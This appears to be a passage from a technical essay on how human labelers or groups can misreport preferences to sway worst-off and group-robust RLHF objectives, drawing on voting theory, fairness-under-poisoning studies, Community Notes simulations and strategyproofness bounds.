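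With k groups, the limit on a group's influence is the largest weight it could receive. Let $V(\pi)$ be the robust welfare of policy π calculated from true utilities and $\hat V(\pi)$ the same quantity after group i's false report. Write $\bar w_i$ for the largest weight the set allows group i, and suppose the lie changes the group's reported utility by at most δ for any policy. Every weighted sum then changes by at most $\bar w_i \delta$, and so does the lowest of them:

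$$\big|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)\big| \le \bar w_i\,\delta$$

With k groups, $\bar w_i$ is 1/k if the weights are fixed and equal, and 1 if all weights are allowed. Going from the average to the worst-off objective therefore multiplies the possible shift by ten when there are ten groups.

Developers can choose an objective between equal weights and the worst-off objective by capping the weights. If the cap is 1/m, for a whole number m, the lowest weighted welfare is the average utility of the m worst-off groups. With ten groups and a cap of 0.2, the developer maximizes the average of the lowest five. One group can then shift the objective by up to 0.2δ, which is twice the maximum under equal weights and a fifth of the maximum under the worst-off objective.

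The cap also limits the damage from a lie. If a group understates its utility by up to δ, the policy that training selects has a true robust welfare at most $\bar w_i \delta$ below the best achievable. The limit is tighter for a pure level misreport, because only the spread between the group's largest and smallest allowed weights matters. In the caution example at r = 0.1, that spread is 0.2, so adding 0.2 to the loss reduces true robust welfare by at most 0.04. The actual reduction is 0.03.

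However, none of this limits how much a group can gain by lying. Suppose that 100 groups have equal weights and that policies A and B have average utilities of 0.500 and 0.499. One group gets 0.5 from A and 1 from B. If it reports 0 for A, A's average falls by only 0.005, but that is enough for training to select B. The group then gains 0.5. When policies are nearly tied, a cap that looks strict may fail to stop a well-chosen lie from changing the result, though the loss in average welfare will be small.

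A small lie by a better-off group may have no effect. Suppose group 2 in the caution example has an extra loss of 0.5 that no choice of x can remove, perhaps because the model works badly in that group's language. At r = 0.1 the developer gives group 2 its maximum weight of 0.6 and selects x = 0.6, where group 1's loss is 0.36 and group 2's is 0.66. If group 1 adds less than 0.3 to its reported loss, it still looks better off than group 2, so its weight stays at 0.4 and x stays at 0.6. Adding more than 0.3 lowers x, and adding 0.7 lowers it to 0.4.

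This buffer equals 0.5 − 2r, so it shrinks as the weight set widens. At r = 0.25, training already equalizes the two losses, at x = 0.75, and even the smallest level misreport by group 1 has an effect. Scale misreports can work even when there is a buffer. At r = 0.1, group 1 can move x from 0.6 to 0.43 by doubling its reported loss, because it keeps a weight of 0.4 even when it appears better off. Under the full worst-off objective, a group that is strictly better off than the worst has no weight, so small misreports of any kind don't change the policy.

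### Voters who do not know the rule

The weight set describes the developer's uncertainty, not the participants'. Once the developer has chosen a set, the reports determine the policy, so a group that knows the set can work out which misreports would benefit it. Voting theorists have studied uncertainty among participants by asking what happens when voters don't know how the votes will be counted.

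Elkind and Erdélyi (2012), in *Manipulation Under Voting Rule Uncertainty*, give the example of graduate students who rank candidates for a faculty job without knowing how the hiring committee will use the rankings. In their model, a manipulator knows the other votes and a list of possible rules, and looks for one ballot that makes a favourite candidate win under every rule on the list. Elkind and Erdélyi ask how hard it is to compute such a ballot.

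For several individual standard rules, a simple procedure finds a successful ballot if there is one. The manipulator ranks the favourite first, then fills each lower place with any candidate who would still score less than the favourite if ranked there. Elkind and Erdélyi prove that combining any finite list of such rules doesn't make manipulation hard to compute, because the same procedure works as long as the manipulator only places candidates who stay behind the favourite under every rule.

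They did find exceptions, but only by inventing strange rules. Two of these rules each have a loophole that makes manipulation easy, but no ballot can use both loopholes, so finding one that succeeds under both rules is computationally hard. Their results concern how hard it is to find a successful lie, not how often one exists. Requiring a ballot to succeed under more rules can reduce the number of elections in which such a ballot exists, but never increase it.

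Holliday and Pacuit (2019), in *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*, examine how often a voter has a reason to lie. The voter knows the other votes and the list of possible methods, but not which one will be used. Holliday and Pacuit define three kinds of manipulation, which reflect different attitudes to risk. A *sure* manipulation improves the outcome under every method on the list. A *safe* manipulation never makes the outcome worse and improves it under at least one method. An *expected* manipulation is more likely to help than to hurt, given probabilities for the methods.

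Uncertainty about the voting method can eliminate sure manipulation. With three candidates and four voters, some voter can gain by lying in 25% of all possible sets of ballots under the Borda count, which awards points by rank, and in 15% under a version of Nanson's method, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores. If voters know only that one of the two will be used, sure manipulation is never possible, and Holliday and Pacuit prove that this remains true for any larger number of voters. It is no longer true with four candidates. They also show that with enough candidates and voters, no selection from ten of their eleven methods eliminates sure manipulation in every election.

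Safe manipulation is harder to prevent, and uncertainty can increase it. With three candidates and seven voters, more sets of ballots allow a safe lie when voters are unsure whether Borda or instant-runoff voting applies than when they know. A lie that makes no difference under one method is still safe if it helps under the other. But with six voters, uncertainty between instant-runoff voting and Coombs's method, which removes the candidate with the most last places, leaves fewer safe lies than either method alone.

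### Keeping the weights secret

Hiding r does not give similar protection against most of the lies available to group 1 in the caution example. Adding to its reported loss never hurts group 1 and helps at any r above zero, so it is a safe manipulation. Multiplying the loss by 4 gives group 1 a policy between 0.20 and 0.33, which is better for it than the honest 0.50 at every width. Pretending that anything above 0.1 is unbearable also gives it a better policy than honesty at every width. These two lies are sure manipulations, and group 1 can use them without risk even if it knows nothing about r, as long as group 2 is honest.

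The compromise example in the previous section gives a similar result for a much smaller lie. There, group 1 gains by reporting that the compromise C is worth 0.5 when it is really worth 0.6. The lie leaves the policy unchanged under equal fixed weights, gives group 1 a share of its favourite response once r exceeds about 0.045, and does not leave the group worse off at any width.

Keeping r secret does work against scale misreports when the developer sets zero at each group's worst outcome, because a group that doesn't know r can't tell whether to scale its reported utility up or down. If group 1 multiplies its utility by 4, the policy moves to 0.27 when r is 0.1 and to 0.87 when r is 0.5. If it thinks these two widths equally likely, its expected true loss is about 0.41, compared with 0.25 if it reports honestly. Dividing by 4 is no safer, because it moves the policy to about 0.13 under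 the worst-off objective but to 0.80 under the average one.

In *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (2026) deliberately use this kind of ignorance. They study a planner who sets prices for a network of firms or users, each with private costs and each affected by its neighbours' efforts. Whether an agent would be better off with a stronger or a weaker preference for some activity depends on how much of its position in the network it owes to others. Agents can't work this out without seeing the network, so the planner withholds that information to encourage truthful reports. This is a pricing problem and involves no model training, but the condition for success looks the same. Secrecy deters lying when it hides which direction of lie is profitable, but not when it hides only the size of the gain.

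Voting methods often meet this condition because changing a ballot can elect a better candidate under one method and a worse one under another. Changing r usually just makes a lie more or less effective. Hiding the zero point would protect the developer better, because it does affect the direction, but it wouldn't stop the small lie about C. Secrecy also makes the developer less accountable, since outsiders can't check that it applied the objective it promised.

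### Weights that respond to reports

Holliday and Pacuit add that whoever runs such an election should fix the method before seeing the votes, because otherwise they could pick the one that produces the winner they want. In robust training, the developer fixes the set of possible weights in advance but can't do the same for the weights used, because those depend on which groups appear from the reports to be doing badly.

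A developer could instead draw the weights at random before any reports arrive and then maximize the weighted sum. Suppose group 1's weight is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Truthful reports then lead to x = 0.6 or x = 0.4, and each group's expected loss is 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 from the robust objective. But level misreports no longer work, because they can't affect weights that are already fixed.

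Scale misreports still work when the weights are random. If group 1 multiplies its loss by 4, the policy falls to 0.27 when group 1's weight is 0.4 and to 0.14 when it is 0.6. Under the robust objective with the same range of weights, the policy falls only to 0.27. Random weights therefore prevent one kind of misreport but make scale misreports somewhat more rewarding. They stop scale misreports only if the draw always gives one group all the weight, which is random dictatorship, and then the groups lose any benefit from compromise.

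Wojtowicz and colleagues give a general test for methods that respond to reports. A participant's menu is the set of outcomes it could bring about by changing its own report while everyone else's stay fixed. A method is strategyproof exactly when a truthful participant always gets its favourite outcome from its menu. In the caution example at r = 0.1, group 1 can reach anything from 0.4 to 0.6 by changing its level. Its favourite is 0.4, but an honest report gets it 0.5. The menu is 2r wide, so if groups could misreport only their level, the method would pass the test at r = 0 and fail at every other r. If they can also change their scale, the menu runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and the method fails at every r.

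Under this test, a group's weight may depend on other people's reports, or on evidence that the group doesn't control. For example, a developer could use an independent audit to estimate which groups the current model serves badly, and set the weights accordingly before collecting new preferences. The new reports could not affect those weights, although a group that expected another audit might have a reason to behave differently during it.

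Current training methods often let the weights respond continuously. Lee and colleagues' October 2026 method trains one model to follow any requested mix of qualities, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful, with the mix written into the prompt. Before each training step, the developer draws eight mixes from a probability distribution, scores the model's responses, and shifts the distribution toward mixes that scored badly. The model then trains on mixes from the new distribution. In a test that traded harmlessness against helpfulness, the worst-served mix scored 0.76 under this method and 0.41 under the best competing method.

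Lee and colleagues only loosely limit how far the distribution can shift. With two qualities, the distribution has two parameters, which must each stay between 0.001 and 100, and the average weight on a quality is its parameter divided by the sum of both. That average can therefore reach 99.999%. The limit is meant to keep the calculations stable and would barely restrain a participant who had found a way to attract weight. A range of 1 to 3 would cap the average at 75%.

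Lee and colleagues' main text doesn't consider false reports. The scores come from reward models that stay fixed during training. If a developer applied the weights to groups instead of qualities, a group couldn't change the weights with a level misreport, which adds a constant to all of its rewards. This is because, when updating the distribution, Lee and colleagues score each response by comparing its reward with the rewards of the other responses in the same batch, and adding a constant changes none of these comparisons. Each group's average score in a batch would always be one half, whatever it reported. The developer could therefore learn which mixes a group was relatively unhappy with, but not whether the group was badly served overall.

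Groups could still exaggerate. The policy itself trains on the original rewards, so for any given mix, a group that multiplied its rewards would pull the policy toward its preferred responses, as it would under an average objective.

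## How small or coordinated groups gain influence

A cap on a group's weight limits the influence of the whole group, but the members share that weight, so each person has more influence in a small group than in a large one. Suppose 1,000 labelers take part in training. An average objective that counts everyone equally gives each labeler 1/1,000 of the total weight. A worst-off objective can give all the weight to a single group of 20. If the developer averages the members' reports to get the group's report, each member then has 1/20 of the total, fifty times as much.

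In general, a member of group g has at most this share of the total weight:

$$\frac{\bar w_g}{n_g}$$

Here $\bar w_g$ is the largest weight the group can receive and $n_g$ is the number of people in it. If the weight set caps every group at 0.2, each of the 20 people has a weight of at most 1/100, which is still ten times their share under the average objective.

Groups this small are realistic. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a paper on disagreement in human feedback, cites PRISM, a preference dataset covering 1,500 people from 75 countries. Grouping them by country would give an average of 20 people per group.

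In the two-response example, group 1 gets utility p, the probability of response A, and group 2 gets 1 − p. Suppose group 1 has 20 members and group 2 has 980. Truthful reports lead to p = 50%. If one member of group 1 subtracts 0.5 from their utilities, the group's mean falls by 0.025 and p rises to 51.25%. The same lie by one member of group 2 lowers p by less than 0.03 percentage points. If all 20 members of group 1 tell this lie, p rises to 75%, so 2% of the labelers move the policy by 25 percentage points.

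A group has this extra influence only while it appears to be among the worst off. A developer could reduce the influence by requiring groups to have at least 100 members, which limits each person's share to 1/100. But the smallest minorities would then have to join groups with different preferences, and the combined group's average might not show how badly the policy serves the minority.

### Copies and inflated numbers

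Some tricks that work under an average objective fail under a worst-off one. Suppose 40 labelers want A and 60 want B, with equally strong preferences. If the developer weights groups by size, training selects B. The A side can reverse this by registering 30 false accounts, which would give it 70 votes to 60, unless the developer has some way of checking or charging for claimed members. The worst-off objective gives p = 50% before and after, because group size doesn't enter the calculation. Registering the whole group a second time doesn't help either, since repeating a number never changes the minimum:

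$$\min(u_1, u_1, u_2) = \min(u_1, u_2)$$

Copying again benefits a group under a robust objective between the two extremes. In the earlier case of ten groups and a cap of 0.2, only the five worst-off groups count. A badly served group that registers twice fills two of those five places, so its maximum weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

False accounts can also help under the worst-off objective if they join someone else's group. If 30 false accounts join a group of 20, they supply 60% of its mean report. The group's weight doesn't change, but the false accounts now largely determine what the group appears to want.

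### How the developer draws the groups

The easiest way to form groups is to ask people which one they belong to. This lets people with an unusual need identify themselves, but it also lets anyone move to a small group or start a new one. Suppose 500 labelers want A and 500 want B, and the developer treats each side as a group. If 20 people on the A side subtract 0.5 from the utilities they report, their side's mean falls by 0.02 and p rises from 50% to 51%. If the same 20 people first register as a separate group, the same lie raises p to 75%.

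Demographic groups are harder to create at will, at least if the developer can verify people's age, country or language. Ramesh and colleagues' method works with predefined groups like these. But people in the same demographic group may want different things, so the group's mean can hide a badly served minority.

Chakraborty and colleagues avoid both problems by clustering people according to their labels and training a separate reward model for each cluster. They choose the number of clusters in advance. In their larger experiment, half of the 60 simulated users in the training data had one set of preferences and half had another. By the fourth round of clustering, the method had put every user in the right cluster.

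Because the clustering groups people by how similar their answers are, people who agree to report the same false preferences can create a group of their own. If the coalition is distinct enough to get its own reward model, its small size makes no difference in the second stage of training. Fixing the number of clusters adds another risk. With two clusters and three sets of people (a majority, an honest minority and a coalition), two of the sets must share a cluster. If the coalition takes the second cluster, the honest minority is grouped with the majority and loses the protection that the method was meant to give it.

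No published experiment appears to have tested whether a coalition can do this. Chakraborty and colleagues' main experiments include no strategic labelers, and two equal groups with clearly different preferences are easy to separate by clustering. It is unknown how large or distinctive a coalition would have to be to succeed in real preference data.

### Two opposite meanings of "robust"

Discarding extreme reports, an obvious defence, conflicts with the reason for protecting the worst-off. Worst-case training gives more weight to data that the model fits badly, in case the model serves some people badly, whereas outlier-resistant statistics, such as medians and averages that drop the highest and lowest values, give such data less weight in case it is wrong. Researchers call both approaches "robust".

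Suppose nine groups report losses of about 0.3 and a tenth reports 0.9. The worst-off objective concentrates on the tenth group, whereas an average that drops the extremes leaves it out. The reported loss is 0.9 whether the group is neglected or lying, so the developer can't tell from the number alone which treatment is right.

Researchers who clean preference data face the same difficulty. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) applies an automatic error-finding tool to HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, and the tool flags 125,334 of 321,600 comparisons (39%) as possibly wrong. Such tools look for labels to which a model assigns low probability given the rest of the data, and these can include a minority's honest choices. *CleanRM* (2026) gives the example of a choice between a more practical response and a more empathetic one. Both can be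 reasonable, so people's choices vary more.

*MaxMin-RLHF* and *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) take opposite approaches to unusual labels. *When Preferences Diverge*, which concerns image generators, counts noisy labels among "minority preferences" and reduces their influence so that the model follows the general public. *MaxMin-RLHF* might give the same labels their own reward model and train the main model to score well on it.

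Even filtering out careless annotators can change the result substantially. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators who often contradicted themselves. This reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that training often treats noise as preference. A strategic labeler who lies consistently would pass their filter and have more influence once the inconsistent annotators were gone.

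### What happens to fair models when the data is bad

Experiments on classifiers, which sort cases into categories, show how much protecting smaller groups can add to the damage from bad data. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained models on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. Some models had to meet a fairness constraint that required error rates to match, exactly or within a set margin, for Black and white defendants with the same true outcome. Chang and colleagues then added a biased selection of records and repeated each experiment 100 times.

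The table gives the largest difference in error rates between the two groups on new data. The biased records amounted to 10% of the clean training data. Chang and colleagues selected one set of records to damage unconstrained models and another to damage fair ones, without changing any labels.

| Largest gap allowed in training | Gap after clean training | Gap after biased records |
|---|---|---|
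| No limit | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

On clean data, the constraint made the model treat the groups more equally. With the biased records added, every constrained model treated the groups less equally than the unconstrained one, and the strictest constraint led to the largest gap. The constrained models also lost more accuracy. When the added records amounted to 20% of the clean data, the constrained models did little better than always guessing the more common outcome. Chang and colleagues found the same patterns in Adult, another standard dataset for fairness research.

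The biased records had little effect on unconstrained models, which classified almost none of them correctly. Models with a limit of 0.01 got about 20% of them right, and almost 40% when there were twice as many, but were less accurate on the clean data. Careless errors did much less harm. When Chang and colleagues instead added randomly chosen records with reversed labels, the gap under the 0.01 limit was only 0.07.

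These results indicate how much leverage a protective constraint can create, but not how much strategic labelers would gain. The constraint equalizes error rates rather than maximizing the lowest utility. The simulated adversary also knew the clean data and wanted only to make the model worse.

In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) compared methods for federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without pooling their data. One method is closer to a worst-off objective. It gives extra weight to devices with high losses, and Mohri and colleagues' worst-case objective is a special case of it. Li and colleagues corrupted the labels on some devices and measured accuracy only on the honest ones. The table shows the results for images of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and handwritten characters (FEMNIST).

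| Training method | Clothing, clean data | Clothing, 20% of devices corrupted | Characters, clean data | Characters, 20% of devices corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.911 | 0.897 | 0.804 | 0.773 |
| Extra weight on high losses | 0.909 | 0.751 | 0.809 | 0.636 |
| Ditto | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.834 | 0.802 |

Corrupted labels lowered accuracy on the clothing data by 1.4 percentage points with the plain average, but by almost 16 with the method that gives extra weight to high losses. Increasing that weight reduced accuracy further. Li and colleagues also tried several outlier-resistant methods, including taking medians and removing extreme updates. These either performed less evenly across honest devices than the plain average did or failed to protect the model.

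Ditto did better by giving each device its own model and pulling it toward a shared one. A chatbot developer could likewise personalize responses, so that a labeler's false report mainly affects that labeler's own version. That would remove much of the conflict over tone or length, but not over rules that must be the same for everyone, such as which requests the model should refuse.

### Attempts to combine the two kinds of robustness

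Later work has identified why the two aims conflict and found partial remedies. *Contextures* (2025) returns to COMPAS and divides the defendants into four groups by race and sex. Wrong labels barely affected ordinary average training, but they badly degraded two worst-case methods and made their training unstable. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a 2021 remedy that discards a fraction of the samples with the highest losses before applying worst-case training. However, this could also discard samples from a very small, badly served group.

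*FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared federated learning participants who had unusual data with those who had wrong labels. Both groups had high losses, in overlapping ranges. Methods that gave more weight to high losses therefore favoured the mislabeled data as well, and filters that gave less weight to high losses also reduced the weight of the unusual data.

In one test on images of skin diseases, some participants had distorted images and others had wrong labels. Accuracy on the worse-served type of image was 38% with plain averaging and 48% with the best fairness method. Adding a noise filter to that method cut accuracy to 23%. On a set of everyday images, however, a different filter raised another fairness method's accuracy from 69% to 76%, so combining a filter with a fairness method doesn't always reduce accuracy.

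Wu and colleagues' own method reached 54% on the skin images. Besides the loss, it measures how clearly the model separates a participant's images into clusters, without using the labels. A high loss with poor separation suggests that the images are unusual. If the model separates the images well but the loss is still high, the labels are probably wrong.

Preference training has no obvious equivalent of this second measure. A photograph of a skin lesion has a correct diagnosis whoever labels it, so a model trained on other people's images can detect a wrong label. But if a group reports that it strongly dislikes cautious answers, nobody can tell from other groups' preferences whether that is true.

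*Fairis* (2026) adds that many filters flag contributions that are far from the rest, and data that harms fairness may not stand out. The small lie about the compromise in the two-group example would probably pass such a filter because it changed very few of group 1's choices.

Filtering can still help minorities when the bad data is harming them. In *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), an attack almost destroyed a model's ability to detect the rarer category in its data. The model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.72 to 0.03. Outlier-resistant averaging raised it to 0.39. However, the minority in that study was a category of cases, not a group of people with their own preferences.

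Theorists have begun to study worst-case training and resistance to outliers together. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) sets out a single problem that includes both as special cases. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* that worst-group training can stay within a constant factor of the best achievable result even when some labels are arbitrarily wrong. Their proof covers a model with one artificial neuron, which is far simpler than a language model.

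A developer could also apply the two treatments at different levels, protecting the worst-off group while limiting the effect of extreme reports within each group. *FedTilt* (2025) includes a toy example with two participants in which reducing the influence of outliers still left both about equally well served. In a group of 20 whose members each get 0.5, one person who reports 0 lowers the mean to 0.475 but leaves the median at 0.5. Using the median would remove most of a lone liar's fiftyfold advantage, but a coalition of 11 could still set the group's median despite being only about 1% of the 1,000 labelers.

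### Community Notes

Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X, is a large working example of a system that requires agreement across viewpoints. Users write notes on misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then treats each rating as the sum of four parts:

$$\text{rating} \approx m + \ell_u + h_n + v_u\, v_n$$

Here m is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $\ell_u$ is the leniency of user u and $h_n$ is the helpfulness of note n. The values $v_u$ and $v_n$ place users and notes on a single scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when a user and a note lean the same way. X publishes a note only if its estimated helpfulness is above 0.4 and its estimated viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

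If all the positive ratings for a note come from one side, the algorithm attributes them largely to shared viewpoint, so a large majority can't get a note published on its own. This protects the other side, as a worst-off objective would, but it also gives that side power to block notes. Like MaxMin-RLHF's clusters, the algorithm's estimates of people's viewpoints come from the same ratings that people may be falsifying.

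Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on artificial ratings to see how much a minority could block. Each simulation had 10,750 raters, 20,000 notes and about 1.8 million ratings, in a pattern modelled on X's real data. Truong and colleagues set the true helpfulness of every note, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

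Even when all raters were honest and unpolarized, 30–40% of helpful notes remained unpublished. Truong and colleagues then made some raters mark down notes that were helpful enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the algorithm published no helpful notes. A coordinated group that marked down only notes with a particular leaning could block all of them with about 20% of the raters, while leaving other notes largely unaffected. In polarized populations, or where people mostly rated notes from one side, a smaller group was enough. The share needed to block 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%.

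To filter out unreliable raters, the algorithm removes anyone whose ratings match its verdicts less than two thirds of the time. In the simulations with uncoordinated raters, this worked well against a modest number of bad raters but broke down at about 12%, because by then they had changed the verdicts enough to look reliable. Outlier filters that compare people with a consensus are weakest when the bad raters have helped to form it.

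Unlike real raters, the simulated bad raters knew exactly which notes were helpful enough to publish, and in the coordinated tests above they never missed a chance to mark one down. The percentages show that the algorithm can fail under these conditions, but not that 5% of X's users could block notes in practice.

There is much less evidence about how real users behave. X's data from June 2025 contains about 133 million ratings by 1.15 million people, but it doesn't record their intentions, and Truong and colleagues do not estimate how many real users rate strategically. They do cite reports of politically motivated down-rating and research that found contributors often want to correct their ideological opponents. They also cite figures showing that X published only 8.3% of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, and that the monthly share of notes rated helpful fell from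 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Strategic rating could contribute to such low figures, but so could poor notes, honest disagreement or a lack of ratings.

Coordinated blocking might still be detectable. In the simulations, the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from around 20% to around 1%, while the share for other notes rose slightly. X could look for a similar one-sided drop, but it would need to classify the notes independently, because the algorithm estimates their leanings less accurately when many ratings are false. The decline in X's data is for all notes together, so it can't be used to tell whether the drop was larger for one side's notes.

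## What guaranteed truthfulness costs in welfare

In the Community Notes simulations, blocking most of the targeted notes took at least 5% of the raters. When a developer trains on average utility, a single dishonest labeler can sometimes do more damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that estimates each labeler's utilities and maximizes a cautious estimate of their average. Their proof assumes unlimited data, which removes the uncertainty in the estimates, so the method maximizes the average itself.

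The table applies their construction to five labelers. As in their counterexamples, each labeler's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. Labeler 1 cares only about the second feature, the other four care mildly about the first, and none of them cares about the third.

| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (0.990, 0, 0) | (0, 0.1, 0.995) |
| Labeler 1, true weights (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 |
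| Each of the other four, weights (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.247 | 0 |
| True average | 0.198 | 0.020 |
| Labeler 1, reported weights (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.995 |
| Reported average | 0.198 | 0.199 |

Labeler 1 claims to care only about the third feature, and training switches from a to b. Labeler 1 gains 0.1 and the other four lose everything. Average welfare falls from its maximum to a tenth of that. In the general proof, labeler 1's true gain from b can be arbitrarily small, and the approximation ratio falls towards zero as that gain shrinks.

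Limiting the size of the weights wouldn't help, because the false weights are no larger than the true ones. Rescaling every report to run from 0 to 1 would stop this lie, since the other four labelers would then outweigh labeler 1 by four to one. But labelers could still lie in other ways, and Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that ruling out every lie can greatly reduce welfare.

### Turning an election into a training problem

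The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem about elections, which Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in 1975. Suppose voters may rank the candidates in any order, at least three candidates can win, and the voting rule doesn't use chance. Then the rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always elects the favourite of one fixed voter.

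To apply this to RLHF, take any election with k voters and m candidates. Turn each voter into a labeler and each candidate into a response with a feature of its own, so that labelers can value each response independently. Then convert each ranking into utilities, using a very small number δ:

$$u(\text{1st}) = 1, \qquad u(\text{2nd}) = 1-\delta, \qquad u(j\text{th}) = \delta\,(m-j) \ \text{ for } j > 2$$

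A labeler with these utilities likes its top two responses almost equally and gets almost nothing from the rest.

Running the training method on these utilities and electing the response it selects gives a voting rule. A voter who submits a false ranking is in effect a labeler who submits a false report, so if the training method is strategyproof, the voting rule is too. By the theorem, the rule must then either be a dictatorship or have at most two candidates who can ever win, and both kinds of rule do badly in some cases.

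- If labeler 1 is the dictator, suppose it ranks response a first and b second, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. Training selects a, which is worth 1 to labeler 1 and nothing to anyone else, so average welfare is 1/k. Response b would have given everyone at least 1 − δ.
- If training can only ever select x or y, suppose everyone puts two other responses at the top. Average welfare is then close to 0, although a response that everyone values at nearly 1 was available.

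As δ shrinks, the loss in average welfare approaches at least (k − 1)/k. This is Kleine Buening and colleagues' main negative result, and it means that the worst-case approximation ratio of a strategyproof method is at most 1/k:

$$\text{worst-case loss} \ \ge\ \frac{k-1}{k}, \qquad \text{worst-case approximation ratio} \ \le\ \frac{1}{k}$$

More data doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the developer knows each report exactly.

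### Why chance does not remove the loss

Suppose four labelers each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them, and share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Every other response is worth almost nothing to them. A policy that always gives the shared second choice has an average welfare of 0.99. A policy that follows one labeler, whether fixed or picked at random, has an average welfare of about 0.25.

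Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use chance, showing that a strategyproof one must be a lottery over rules that depend on one voter's ranking and rules that can elect only one of two fixed candidates. The two-candidate rules help little in finding the shared second choice. If any of 100 responses might be the shared one, each such rule covers at most two of them, so at least one response gets no more than a 2% chance from these rules. In a case where that response is the shared second choice, average welfare would be at most about 0.26 if the remaining rules were all dictatorships.

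Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof treats the rules that depend on one voter as dictatorships, but Gibbard's theorem allows others. For example, a developer could pick a labeler at random, then choose randomly between that labeler's top two responses. No labeler could gain by lying, and with the four labelers above, average welfare would be 0.62. The bound still holds, but proving it takes a harder example. If each labeler has nine private favourites ahead of the shared response, all worth nearly 1, this rule never selects the shared response. A rule that drew evenly from a labeler's top ten would select it only a tenth of the time, and never if each labeler had more than nine such favourites.

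### How much the bound should worry a developer

Under the bound, a strategyproof method with 1,000 labelers can guarantee at most a thousandth of the best achievable welfare. It would do that badly only if almost everyone got nothing from the response it selected while another response suited them all. Real labelers often agree, and a dictator who shares the majority's tastes would do little harm. If each of k labelers has utilities that run from 0 to 1, a dictatorship also guarantees an average utility of at least 1/k, because the dictator alone contributes that much.

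Whether a strategyproof method or Pessimistic Social Welfare is better in practice depends on how often labelers lie and how much they disagree, which the theorem does not cover. A strategyproof method may look better on worst cases alone, because the ratio of Pessimistic Social Welfare can fall almost to zero. But that happens only if someone lies, whereas a dictatorship, which is strategyproof, ignores all but one labeler even when everyone is honest.

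The proof also assumes that labelers can have any preferences. Fotakis's *Mechanism Design without Money* lists restricted preferences, randomization and payments among the ways around the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Payments charge or reward labelers depending on what they report. A developer could also let labelers gain slightly from lying, and Kleine Buening and colleagues' own median algorithm both allows this and restricts the problem.

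Another option is to count fewer lies as profitable. In Gibbard's result for lotteries, a lie is profitable if it would help the voter under at least one set of preference strengths that fits their ranking. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) counts a lie only if it would help under every such set. Under this weaker standard, a rule that uses chance can come arbitrarily close to a deterministic voting rule, which Gibbard's standard doesn't allow. But labelers know roughly how strongly they feel, so some could still gain by lying.

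Kleine Buening and colleagues' bound applies to average welfare. A fixed dictator does even worse under the worst-off objective, because the lowest utility can be 0 when another response would have given everyone nearly 1. Picking the dictator uniformly at random gives every labeler an expected utility of at least 1/k if utilities run from 0 to 1. With unrestricted preferences, a developer willing to randomize can therefore guarantee the same fraction under either objective, but differences appear once preferences have more structure.

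### One setting on a scale

Suppose the policy is again a single number, such as how cautious a model is, and each labeler's loss is the distance between that number and their ideal. In *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) study this problem as choosing where to build a library on a street, and ask how close a strategyproof rule can come to the best location.

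Choosing the median of the reported ideals is strategyproof and minimizes the total distance between the policy and people's ideals. Any shift away from the median takes the policy that much further from at least half of the people and at most that much closer to the rest, so the total can't fall. A labeler whose ideal is below the median can change the result only by claiming an ideal above it, which moves the policy further from their own ideal. Even a coalition can't lie in a way that benefits all its members.

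A developer who wants to minimise the largest distance to any labeler's ideal should pick the midpoint between the two most extreme ideals, but this rewards exaggeration. If the ideals are 0 and 1, the labeler at 1 can report 2 and move the midpoint from 0.5 to 1.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule can always keep the largest distance below twice the minimum. Suppose one could, and that it selects 0.6 when the reports are 0 and 1. Now suppose the labelers' true ideals are 0 and 0.6. To stay below twice the minimum, the rule must select something strictly between them. But the labeler at 0.6 could then report 1 and get 0.6, so the rule isn't strategyproof. The same argument works for any number in place of 0.6, with the labelers' roles reversed if it is below 0.5. Always choosing the lowest reported ideal achieves the factor of 2, as does choosing the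 median.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz's randomized rule reduces the factor to 1.5. It selects the lowest ideal with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2. If the labeler with the highest ideal exaggerates by a small amount d, the midpoint moves d/2 closer to their true ideal and the highest point moves d away from it. On average, the labeler gains d/4 from the first change and loses d/4 from the second, so exaggerating doesn't help. When the ideals are 0 and 1, the expected largest distance is 0.75, compared with 0.5 at the midpoint.

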